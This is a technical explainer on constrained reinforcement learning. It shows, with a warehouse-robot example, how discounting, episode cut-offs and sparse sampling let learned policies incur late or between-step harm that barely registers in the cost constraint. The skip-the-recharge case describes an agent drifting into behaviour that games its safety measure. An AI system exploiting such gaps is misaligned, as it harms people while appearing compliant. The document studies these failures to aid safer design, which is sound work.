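# How cost constraints miss harm that comes late, after the episode ends or between control steps

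## How a constraint turns behavior over time into one number

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which marks harm or rule-breaking, and the program must keep the accumulated cost under a limit while it pursues the reward. Because the limit applies to a single number for a whole stretch of behavior, someone has to decide how to combine the costs of harm at different moments. Each of the usual methods gives some harm little or no weight.

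Suppose a program steers a robot that delivers parcels in a warehouse. The program is the agent. At each step, once a second, the agent observes the state (position, speed, battery charge and the parcel on board) and picks an action, such as a wheel speed and a steering angle, which the robot holds until the next step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions from states, possibly with some randomness. The agent earns reward for each parcel delivered. Part of the floor is off limits because people work there, but cutting through it makes most trips shorter. The designer therefore records a cost of 1 at each step when the robot is inside this zone and 0 at every other step. An episode is one training run from start to finish, which lasts 1,000 steps in this example.

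Instead of defining a separate cost, the designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is weaker because an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere, or if the designer scaled the penalty badly. With a separate cost, the designer sets a limit on harm, and the algorithm works out how heavily to weigh the cost against the reward.

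### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for this arrangement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, a cost function c and a budget d. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The task is to find the policy π that solves

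$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where J_R is the expected accumulated reward and J_C the expected accumulated cost, both reckoned from the start of the episode. In the most common version both are discounted sums:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step multiplies the weight of a cost by γ. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) still give this as the standard formulation in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) allow cost and reward to have separate discount factors.

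The budget has the same unit as the accumulated cost. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robot tasks, comes with a limit of 25, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With that budget and no discounting, the warehouse robot could spend an average of 25 seconds per episode in the forbidden zone.

The constraint limits average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the budget. An exercise in Bista supposes a budget of 8 and two policies, one with a reward of 90 and a cost of 12, the other with a reward of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first policy for its higher reward, but that policy exceeds the budget. A CMDP also allows the robot to choose between the policies at random before each episode. If it follows the first with probability 3/7, its expected cost is exactly 8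 and its expected reward is about 78.6, which is more than the second policy earns. This mixture satisfies the constraint, although the robot exceeds the budget by half in an average of three episodes out of seven.

Many algorithms enforce the budget through a price. They subtract the excess cost, multiplied by a number λ, from the reward, and maximize

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

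λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which Bista describes as a learned price of constraint violation. After each round of training, the algorithm adds a small multiple of J_C − d to λ but never lets it fall below zero, so λ rises when the policy's cost is above the limit d and falls when it is below. With λ = 2, the costly policy above scores 82 and the cautious one 76. With λ = 3, the cautious policy scores higher, 79 against 78. The two scores are equal at λ = 20/7, or about 2.86. If the algorithm can only switch between these two policies, λ will move back and forth across that value, and the policy's cost will alternate between above and below the limit. Real training shows similar swings, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the update of λ as a feedback control problem to damp them.

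The other piece of machinery is the critic, a learned estimate of what is still to come from a given state. Safe reinforcement learning commonly uses two, one for future reward and one for future cost. The cost critic estimates

$$V_C(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

so that the robot, at a fork in the aisle, has a forecast of the cost that each branch leads to and need not wait for the end of the episode. The algorithm usually trains this estimate by bootstrapping: it moves V_C(s) toward the cost just observed plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the cost critic has the same mathematical form as the familiar critic for reward and therefore the same properties, among them that repeated updates of this kind converge to the correct value when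 the calculation is exact. Correct here means correct for the chosen sum. A flawless critic for a discounted sum forecasts a discounted sum, and if late harm weighs next to nothing in the definition, it weighs next to nothing in the forecast.

### Four ways to add up cost

Eitan Altman's standard reference on CMDPs covers total, discounted and average cost in separate chapters, according to Routledge's table of contents. More recently, Wachi and colleagues distinguished seven formulations, several of which limit the cost at individual steps. Four rules for turning costs over time into one number are enough to show where harm can go uncounted.

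The discounted sum is popular partly because it is convenient. A robot that never stops working may accumulate infinite cost, and discounting keeps the total finite. When reward and cost share one discount factor, the reward minus λ times the cost is itself an ordinary reward, so existing algorithms apply with few changes. The discounted sum also equals the expected undiscounted total in a process that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses this equivalence between discounting and a random episode length. With γ = 0.99, the designer is in effect planning for a robot that works for 100 steps on average and then stops, so harm that comes late counts for little. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, make a similar criticism about reward, that discounting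 favors near-term over long-term performance. They add that on the great majority of benchmarks, researchers train agents on a discounted sum and then evaluate them on an undiscounted one.

If the episode has a fixed length T, the designer can drop the weights and take the plain total:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for tasks such as driving a car to a goal among obstacles. A second in the zone now adds the same amount to the total cost at step 5 as at step 995, but adds nothing at step 1,000 because the sum has ended. The total therefore omits anything that behavior during the episode causes after it ends.

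For work without a natural end there is the long-run average. Putting cost in the place of reward in the definition that Zhang and Ross use gives

$$\bar J_C(\pi) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here d is a rate, cost per step. The average includes every step, however late, and under the usual assumption that the robot's movements settle into one lasting statistical pattern, the starting state makes no difference. For the same reason, temporary behavior doesn't affect the average. A robot that spends its whole first day in the forbidden zone and never goes back has a long-run average cost of zero, because a finite sum divided by an ever larger N approaches zero. This is tolerable for wear or energy use but strange for an accident.

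One can also refuse to add at all, and demand that the cost stay below a threshold w at every step:

$$c(s_t,a_t) \le w \quad \text{for all } t.$$

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many important constraints must hold at every step. A robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, however well the robot has behaved over the past hour. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) makes a similar distinction, in which a limit on the sum suits total energy consumption or the overuse of a resource, and a limit at each step suits the avoidance of accidents. A per-step limit can miss small harms that are each below w but add up, as with noise or exhaust fumes. It also misses harm between steps, because it applies only when the program takes a reading.

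Sun, Kim and How (2020), in *FISAR*, rewrite the per-step limit as a cumulative constraint for episodes of finite length. Each step that breaks the limit adds 1 to an undiscounted sum, and the budget for that sum is zero. Converting a cumulative constraint into a per-step limit is harder. In their example, a video-game player can take a certain number of hits before losing, and no fixed per-step limit expresses that.

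Designers sometimes want to limit a probability instead, for example by requiring that the robot have less than a 1% chance of entering the zone at any time during the episode. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 unsafe steps is sufficient, as Wachi and colleagues show, but stricter than necessary. If each visit to the zone lasts ten steps, that budget allows one visit in a thousand episodes, where the designer would have accepted ten. A looser budget can allow a violation in every episode. If the designer requires the robot to be outside the zone for 99% of all steps, averaged over the episode, a robot that spends ten steps out of 1,000 in the zone in every episode meets the requirement, yet its probability of completing an episode without a violation is zero. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement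 Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* therefore calls such averaged conditions necessary but not sufficient for safety, and Mestres and colleagues extend their method to probabilities because the cumulative formulation is not equivalent.

### What the designer wants and what the computer adds up

In the warehouse the designer wants the robot to stay out of the zone, whenever the occasion to enter it may come. Writing x(τ) for the robot's condition at clock time τ, and c(x) for the harm in that condition, the wish is

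$$c(x(\tau)) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \tau \ge 0.$$

A typical training program computes something else. It runs N episodes, reads the state every Δ seconds, and checks whether

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\, c\big(x^{(n)}(k\Delta)\big) \;\le\; d.$$

Averaging over N episodes lets good runs offset bad ones, as in the weighted coin example, but that problem comes from chance. Three other features of the formula concern time, and each lets the constraint miss some harm.

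The weight γ^k creates the discounting gap because it shrinks costs that come late. Suppose the robot skips a recharge at step 50 and uses the time saved to deliver one more parcel. At step 900 its battery dies in the middle of the forbidden zone, and it stays there until the episode ends. The undiscounted total cost is 100, four times the budget of 25. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is less than 0.01.

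The upper limit T − 1 creates the horizon gap because it excludes any cost after the episode ends. If the battery lasts a little longer and the robot stops in the zone at step 1,050, the recorded cost is zero, with or without discounting.

The sampling gap arises because the program takes readings Δ apart. A robot moving at two metres per second takes 0.75 seconds to cross a 1.5-metre-wide corner of the zone. If Δ is longer than that, the robot can be outside the zone at two consecutive readings, and the program records 0 both times. Control engineers have long worried about such inter-sample violations, which begin and end between two control steps.

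Choosing another rule from the list closes only some of these gaps. An undiscounted total counts later costs as much as earlier ones, but it still leaves out costs after the episode ends. A limit at every step also avoids discounting, but it still relies on costs measured only at the control steps.

The robot learns to skip the recharge by trial and error, not by looking for loopholes. Its policy is partly random during training, so it skips the recharge in some episodes and not in others. The episodes in which it skips have a higher reward, because the extra parcel comes early enough to keep much of its weight (about half, with γ = 0.99, if the robot delivers it at step 70). Their recorded cost is hardly different, because the breakdown comes late or after the episode ends. The algorithm then makes the actions from the better-scoring episodes slightly more probable, and after several thousand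 such adjustments the robot skips the recharge routinely. The robot doesn't need to represent the designer's wishes, the budget, or anyone to deceive. A blind search that keeps whatever raises the score will drift toward behavior whose harm adds little to the recorded cost, provided that the behavior also raises the reward.

A familiar warning about misspecified objectives, which Bista gives in connection with human feedback, is that a system may optimize a proxy and miss the intention behind it. Usually the fault is in what the proxy measures, because a sensor fails to detect people or the designer forgot to list some kind of damage. In the warehouse, the fault is in how the costs are accumulated, specifically in the weights, the cut-off and the spacing of the readings. The cost function itself correctly returned 1 for each reading inside the zone and 0 for each reading outside. A sharper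 camera or a more careful definition of the zone would therefore not make skipping the recharge any less rewarding.

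## How discounting lowers the weight of late harm

The warehouse robot that broke down at step 900 spent 100 steps in the forbidden zone, yet its discounted cost was less than 0.01. The total is this small only because discounting multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, which shrinks by the same proportion at every step. Over a long episode, a small change in γ greatly changes the weight of late costs.

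| Discount factor γ | Weight at step 10 | Weight at step 100 | Weight at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | less than 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The value 0.37 appears twice, for γ = 0.99 at step 100 and for γ = 0.999 at step 1,000. It is roughly 1/e, the weight after 1/(1−γ) steps for any discount factor close to 1. That number of steps, called the effective horizon, also equals the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …. With γ = 0.99, a robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever therefore has a total discounted cost of 100, the same as if the first 100 steps counted fully and later steps not at all. In fact the weights decline gradually. For the same γ, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight and the first 300 carry 95%, while all the steps after 1,000 together carry at most 0.004%, however long the robot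 runs. A late event can still matter if it is big enough, as Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out for delayed rewards in *Safe Value Functions*.

Designers sometimes use the effective horizon to convert a limit on how often violations may happen into a discounted budget. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) multiplies the permitted rate by 1/(1−γ), so a rate of one violation in ten steps becomes a budget of 10 when γ = 0.99. The conversion assumes, as the paper states, that violations fall evenly over the episode. At that rate, an episode of 1,000 steps allows 100 violations, and their discounted sum is about 10 if they are spread evenly. The sum is 63 if they all fall in the first 100 steps and 0.007 if they all fall in the last 100. A robot that keeps out of the zone for 230 steps and then stays inside until the end commits 770 violations, but their discounted sum is 9.9, which is within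 the budget.

### Why discounting alone does not favor delay

One might expect an agent to exploit these weights by saving its harmful acts for late in the episode. In the simplest case it has no reason to. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, subtract the priced cost from the reward at each step and discount the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

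An act at step t that brings a reward r and a cost c in the same step contributes γ^t(r − λc) to this sum. Since γ^t is positive, the sign of the contribution depends only on r − λc, not on t.

Suppose a shortcut through the zone brings a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. With λ = 1, the shortcut is worth +1 at step 0 and +0.37 at step 100, so the robot does better to take it immediately. With λ = 2, it is worth −1 at step 0 and −0.37 at step 100, so the robot does better never to take it, which is worth 0. The robot does not gain at any value of λ by refusing the shortcut now and taking the same shortcut later.

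The result has an exception for acts the agent can't avoid. If the robot must cross the zone once to reach its charger, and the crossing has a negative priced value, discounting makes a late crossing preferable to an early one. The result also takes λ as fixed, so it ignores the fact that an unused discounted budget allows more harm the later that harm occurs. Finally, it requires the same discount factor for reward and cost, because with different factors γ_r^t r − λγ_c^t c can change sign as t increases.

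Sun and colleagues remark that cost could have its own discount factor, but they use the reward's to keep the notation simple. When harm arrives together with its benefit, sharing the factor discounts both equally, so the harm doesn't lose weight relative to the benefit.

### When the benefit comes now and the harm later

The safeguard fails once there is a gap between the two. If an act at step t brings its reward immediately and its cost k steps later, it contributes

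$$\gamma^t r - \lambda \gamma^{t+k} c = \gamma^t\big(r - \lambda \gamma^k c\big).$$

The sign again doesn't depend on the step t, so it makes no difference whether the agent acts early or late in a long episode, but it does depend on the delay k between the act and its harm. With γ = 0.99 and k = 300, γ^k is 0.049, so the harm counts for about a twentieth of its size. Take an act with a reward of 1 and a cost of 10, at λ = 1. If the two arrive together, the act is worth −9. If the cost comes 300 steps later, the act is worth +0.51, and the algorithm will reinforce it. The sign changes at a delay of about 230 steps.

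In the warehouse that distance was 850 steps. Discounted to step 50, when the robot skips its recharge, the 100 steps it will later spend in the forbidden zone have a combined weight of 0.012. The extra parcel, delivered 20 steps after the decision, keeps 82% of its value. To make skipping the recharge unattractive, λ would have to exceed 66 times the reward for a parcel. Without discounting, it would only have to exceed a hundredth of that reward.

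The multiplier λ doesn't rise enough to offset the discounting, because the algorithm raises it only when the recorded cost exceeds the budget, and in the standard formulation the recorded cost contains the same tiny weights. A designer could set λ by hand to twenty times its former value, but the same λ applies to harm at every delay. The penalty would then be right for harm that comes 300 steps late and twenty times too high for immediate harm, so the robot would give up useful work to avoid a brief, mild violation.

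### How large a penalty has to be

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a bound on how large a penalty must be to deter an agent from an act whose bad consequence comes later. They subtract the penalty from an ordinary reward and consider systems in which each action has one definite result. In their example, a car approaching a pedestrian reaches a point where it is going too fast to stop in time, although it has not yet hit anyone. They call such a state irrecoverable, because every sequence of actions from there leads to a violation. They assume that the violation follows within H* steps, a limit set in this example by the time the car needs to stop.

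After a violation the agent remains in the unsafe state and pays a penalty C at every further step. Let the ordinary reward per step lie between r_min and r_max. An agent that takes an unsafe action can at best collect r_max for H* steps before the penalties begin. An agent that takes a safe action can, at worst, collect r_min forever. The first H* steps carry a share 1 − γ^{H*} of the total discount weight and all later steps carry the rest, γ^{H*}, so the safe action is better whenever

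$$(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*}\,C < r_{\min}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

The minimum penalty C depends on the delay H* through the factor 1/γ^{H*}, which grows exponentially with H*. Suppose that the warehouse robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, that γ = 0.99, and that it can run for another 300 steps after its last chance to reach its charger. Then 1/γ^{300} is 20.4, and C must exceed 19.4 per step. Because the penalty recurs forever, its discounted total at the breakdown is C/(1−γ), or about 1,940, while the robot's discounted reward can never exceed 100. Other delays give the following thresholds.

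| Steps from the point of no return to the violation | Penalty per step must exceed | Discounted total when the violation occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 300 | 19.4 | 1,940 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

The bound covers the worst case, so a smaller penalty may be enough where a safe action earns more than r_min. But where the extreme rewards do occur, the unsafe action has the higher return under any penalty below the bound.

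Thomas and colleagues tested an algorithm based on this bound on four simulated robots: a hopper, a half-cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for the half-cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm learned a model of each robot's movements, simulated ten steps ahead and set C from the rewards it had observed so far, with γ = 0.99. It earned reward similar to or better than that of several model-free alternatives, with a fraction of their violations. The comparison needs care because the alternatives estimated risk with discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6, chosen by tuning, which give a fall ten steps away a weight of 0.006 or less. Disaster also follows quickly on the mistake in these tasks, so the results are little evidence of how the algorithm would handle a battery that runs down over hundreds of steps.

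An appendix sketches an extension to stochastic systems, but delay is a more serious problem there, and the guarantee for deterministic systems does not carry over in this form. An action counts as unsafe if its risk of eventual failure is at least p, and q is the smallest chance that such an action leads to failure within H steps. The condition on the penalty C has qγ^H − p in the denominator, which must be positive for a large C to help. But the appendix also notes that q can't exceed p, so with γ below 1 the denominator is negative and no penalty satisfies the condition.

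For deterministic systems, Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite penalty always makes the best policy avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable, and that any larger penalty does too. In practice, they expect very large penalties to cause poor exploration and badly scaled numerical problems. Thomas and colleagues saw a mild form of this trade-off, where a larger C reduced violations but slowed the learning of the task.

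Without discounting, the required penalty grows far more slowly. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) study undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. Their threshold is the range of the ordinary rewards times D/K, where D is the longest expected time to reach any end state and K measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. When each action has only one possible result, K is 1, so with rewards between 0 and 1 and D = 1,000, a single penalty of just over 1,000 is enough. The sizes of the two thresholds are not directly comparable, because D covers the whole task and H* covers only the stretch before a violation when it can no longer be avoided. But the ROSARL penalty doubles only when D doubles, while at γ = 0.99, 1/γ^{H*} doubles with every additional 69 steps in H*.

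### The case for discounting

People discount costs partly to keep the sum finite, but this reason has little force for the gravest kind of harm, an error that ends the process. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, consider such errors, for example an explosion in a chemical plant, and assign a cost of 1 once if the error occurs. The undiscounted total is either 0 or 1, so it is already finite, and its average is the probability of ever reaching an error state. A discount factor below 1 would make the risk look smaller the later the explosion came.

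Convergence is a stronger reason to discount. Suppose that two guesses at the cost critic differ by at most 1 in any state. One update adds the same immediate cost to both and multiplies their estimates for the next state by γ, so afterwards they differ by at most γ, and after n updates by at most γⁿ. If γ is below 1, any starting guess therefore converges to the same answer. Bringing the bound down to 0.01 takes about 460 updates with γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 with γ = 0.999, while with γ = 1 the bound never shrinks. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with tasks in which the agent must reach a target without ever entering a forbidden region. Its objective is not a sum of costs, but it too introduces a discount factor because the undiscounted update need not converge.

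As a compromise, Tessler and colleagues train the policy and the critic on a discounted penalty but adjust λ according to the constraint the designer wants, such as a limit on average torque. With a torque limit of 25%, three of six simulated robots finished under the limit and the others finished at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. Torque is a steady cost that follows immediately from the action. If a breakdown came 850 steps after the decision that caused it, λ would rise because the violation would appear in the undiscounted record, but the policy would still learn from a penalty discounted to 0.0002 of its original size.

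Mestres and colleagues, who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a drone, also report that a discount factor below 1 worked better in practice, and they calculate what it can cost. They want the probability of any unsafe step in an episode of T + 1 steps to be at most δ, and they spread this allowance evenly, δ/(T+1) to each step. If the agent keeps to the resulting budget without discounting, the probability is guaranteed. With discounting, the guarantee weakens from δ to κδ, where

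$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

Their humanoid episodes last 500 steps. Over that length, an intended limit of 1% weakens to a guarantee of 1.3% with γ = 0.999 and 30% with γ = 0.99. The worst case is a policy whose unsafe steps all fall at the end. Dividing the allowance by κ restores the original guarantee but makes the policy more cautious. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that a discounted limit can substitute for a limit on probability if γ is close enough to 1 and the horizon is short enough.

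Another defense of discounting is that the distant future is uncertain. The same work on medical treatment gives what it calls a heuristic argument that discounting reduces the damage done by errors in a learned model, which accumulate as the model predicts further ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) gives less weight to training examples in which the violation comes much later, because the earlier state is less certain to have caused it. That seems a reasonable way to weigh evidence, but uncertainty is a poor reason to shrink the harm itself, since a doubtful forecast of a distant accident may be too low as easily as too high, and discounting always lowers it. Uncertainty about the distant future matters less when the agent will be able to correct its course, which it cannot do past the point of no return.

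In theory, discounting does no harm when the cost budget is exactly zero. A single failure at step t has a discounted cost of γ^t, which is above zero however late the failure comes, so Massiani and colleagues show that a policy is safe if and only if its discounted risk is zero. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar result for reaching a safe region in a deterministic system, where discounting changes the value of a state but not whether the value is positive. But a trained critic would have to distinguish a discounted cost such as 0.00004 from 0, and the ordinary error of a neural network is much larger than that.

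The remaining interpretation treats γ as the chance that the process continues after each step, which makes γ^t the probability that it is still running at step t. In *Death and Discounting*, Shwartz (2021) treats the discount factor as a model of a random lifetime. This interpretation suits a safety constraint if the process really does end this way, the agent's behavior doesn't affect the chance of its ending, and the harm stops when the process ends. A rented robot might qualify if its owner is equally likely to recall it at every step, with a small chance each time. The discount factor must then match the actual chance of recall. If the rental lasts 10,000 steps on average, γ should be 0.9999, and the 100 steps in the forbidden zone after step 900 would have a discounted cost of 91, which exceeds the budget of 25.

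Interpreting discounting as a constant chance of stopping at each step doesn't fit a robot on a fixed shift of 1,000 steps. The robot is certain to be running at step 900 unless it has failed, whereas γ = 0.99 implies a chance of about one in 8,500. *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time* notes that a constant chance of stopping assumes a particular distribution of lifetimes, which knowing the average lifetime does not justify. The interpretation also doesn't fit a robot that loses power in an aisle and goes on blocking it, because the harm continues after the robot stops.

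Even a survival constraint can permit late failure if it requires survival only until this random end. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* requires the agent to survive until a random time T, with Pr(T = t) = (1−γ)γ^t, and distinguishes this from safety at every step. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail at step 500 has a 99.3% chance of surviving until T, so it satisfies a requirement of 99% survival.

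## What happens when reward and cost are discounted at different rates

When reward and cost share a discount factor and arrive in the same step, the timing of an act doesn't affect whether its reward outweighs its cost. Timing can matter when the discount factors differ. For example, a robot may lose overall by entering the forbidden zone at step 10 but gain by entering it at step 300, even though the reward and harm are the same both times.

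### Why designers use two discount factors

Reward and cost often have different time scales. *Mixed Criteria*, a survey of such problems by Feinberg and Shwartz, takes examples from economics. Interest rates determine how a firm discounts money, its production costs fall as it gains experience, and the price of computing power falls over time. These three rates need not be equal. A single problem can also use two discount factors to represent a short-term and a long-term goal, with the long-term factor close to 1.

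*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) defines the CMDP with one discount factor for the task and another for safety, and the software library OmniSafe has a separate setting for each. Other recent formulations, including *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026), use a single factor for both.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate discount factor for cost for a practical reason. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy takes over whenever a cost critic's estimate exceeds a threshold. Episodes end at the first violation, and the researchers set the cost factor between 0.5 and 0.85. Raising the factor gave earlier warning of obstacles, but raising it too far spread the estimated risk over so much of the space that the critic's estimates barely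 distinguished safe states from unsafe ones.

A sharper critic gives less warning. In one navigation task, the discount factor was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3, so a certain collision triggered the recovery policy only when it was at most five steps away. In a maze, with values of 0.5 and 0.15, the limit was two steps. In simulation, the system still traded off successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. But more than 80% of its violations in the maze occurred while the recovery policy was already in control, a category that includes cases where the warning came too late.

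### How the price of harm changes during an episode

Give reward the factor γ_r and cost the factor γ_c, and subtract the priced cost as before. Taking γ_r^t outside the bracket gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(\gamma_r^t\, r_t - \lambda \gamma_c^t\, c_t\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_r^t\Big(r_t - \lambda\Big(\frac{\gamma_c}{\gamma_r}\Big)^{t} c_t\Big)\Big].$$

At step t the agent therefore weighs a reward r against λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t c. The weight on cost equals the multiplier λ only at step 0. It is then multiplied by γ_c/γ_r at every step, so it falls toward zero if cost has the smaller discount factor and grows without limit if reward does.

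Suppose the warehouse robot can enter the zone at any step, each visit brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and no visit affects later steps. The robot does better by entering whenever the effective price is below 1.

| Step | Price with γ_r = 0.999, γ_c = 0.99, λ = 10 | Price with γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.999, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 254 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 9.2 |
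| 1,000 | 0.001 | 850 |

In the middle column, the robot stays out of the zone for about 254 steps and then enters at every step. Raising λ only delays the first entry, by 77 steps for each doubling. λ would have to be about 8,400 to deter visits throughout a 1,000-step episode, and no fixed λ is enough if the run never ends.

An algorithm that learns λ makes this worse. With λ = 10 and an endless run, the visits from step 255 onward have a total discounted cost of 7.7. That is well under a budget of 25, so the algorithm lowers λ, and the visits begin earlier. The discounted cost reaches the budget when λ is about 3.5 and the robot enters at every step from 138 onward, which makes 862 visits in the first 1,000 steps. The same budget would allow only 28 visits if the robot made them at the start. The discounted reward is 871 for the late visits and about 28 for the early ones, so the best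 policy is to postpone the visits.

The right-hand column shows the reverse case. The robot enters the zone freely at first and stops after about 254 steps. With a budget of 25, it can make only 25 visits, all at the start, and λ comes to about 0.8. Late harm now carries a heavy penalty, as a designer worried about it would want, but the penalty per unit of cost keeps rising past any sensible level. At a penalty of 850, the robot would give up a reward of 1 to avoid a cost of 0.002.

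A larger cost factor also helps when the harm comes long after the act. If an act brings its reward at step t and its cost k steps later, the penalty relative to the reward is λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t γ_c^k, so a small γ_c lowers the penalty both for acts late in the episode and for long delays before the harm. For the robot that skips its recharge at step 50 and breaks down in the zone at step 900, a cost factor of 0.999 makes the discounted cost of the breakdown 38.7, which exceeds the budget of 25. If the reward factor stays at 0.99, skipping the recharge becomes unattractive once λ exceeds 1.3% of the reward for a parcel, compared with 66 times that reward when both factors are 0.99.

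A designer might go further and limit the long-run average cost while still discounting the reward. Feinberg and Shwartz note that an optimal policy may then not exist. In the warehouse example, the average cost is zero if the robot stops its visits after any finite number of steps, so it can always collect more reward by stopping one step later. But if it never stops, the average cost is 1. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, an early study of sums of discounted and average reward, found that policies that change with time can outperform all those that don't.

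### Which criterion decides the late phase

In a series of papers in the 1990s, Feinberg and Shwartz worked out the form of optimal policies. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) deals with a sum of rewards that each have their own discount factor. The discounted reward minus λ times the discounted cost is a sum of this kind when λ is fixed. With finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy follows one fixed rule from some step onward, though it may change from step to step before then.

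*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) reviews the proof, which also shows what the fixed rule is. In the late phase, every action must be optimal for the criterion with the largest discount factor, considered alone. The other criteria only break ties, in order of their discount factors. If γ_r is larger than γ_c, the policy maximizes reward in the late phase and uses cost only to break ties. If γ_c is larger and λ is above zero, the policy minimizes cost in the late phase and uses reward only to break ties.

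The argument compares two quantities. Take the case where γ_r is larger, and let ε be the smallest loss of discounted reward that a single wrong action can cause, measured from the step at which the agent takes it. The most that such an action could save in priced cost, measured from the same step, is λ times the gap between the highest and lowest discounted cost that any policy can achieve. By step n this saving has shrunk by (γ_c/γ_r)^n relative to reward. Once

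$$\Big(\frac{\gamma_c}{\gamma_r}\Big)^{n}\lambda\,\big(V_C^{\max}-V_C^{\min}\big) < \varepsilon,$$

no saving in cost can justify the loss of reward. In the warehouse, with λ = 10, ε is 1 and the gap is 100, so the condition holds from step 764. The robot actually changes its behavior at step 255. The formula gives a later date because it allows for one action to affect all later costs, and in this example it affects only one.

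The proof needs finite sets of states and actions to guarantee that ε, the size of the smallest possible mistake, is above zero. A robot with a continuous range of speeds can always make a smaller mistake, so its rule may never stop changing, even though the weight on harm still falls.

With a budget, the optimal policy may have to choose some actions at random. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) proves that if at least one policy satisfies the constraints, some optimal policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time from some step onward. Before that step, it may depend on time and choose at random, but randomization adds at most as many actions in total as there are constraints. In the warehouse, which has a single budget, the optimal policy never enters the zone before step 137, enters with a probability of about 6% at step 137, which uses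 up the last fraction of the budget, and enters at every step from 138 onward.

Carmon's account of the late phase concerns sums without a constraint. It also applies under a budget if some policy costs strictly less than the budget. An optimal policy then also maximizes reward minus λ times cost for some finite λ, and the shrinking ratio of the cost discount to the reward discount eventually makes the cost term negligible, however large λ is. With a budget of zero, there may be no such λ, and the constraint can keep affecting the policy indefinitely.

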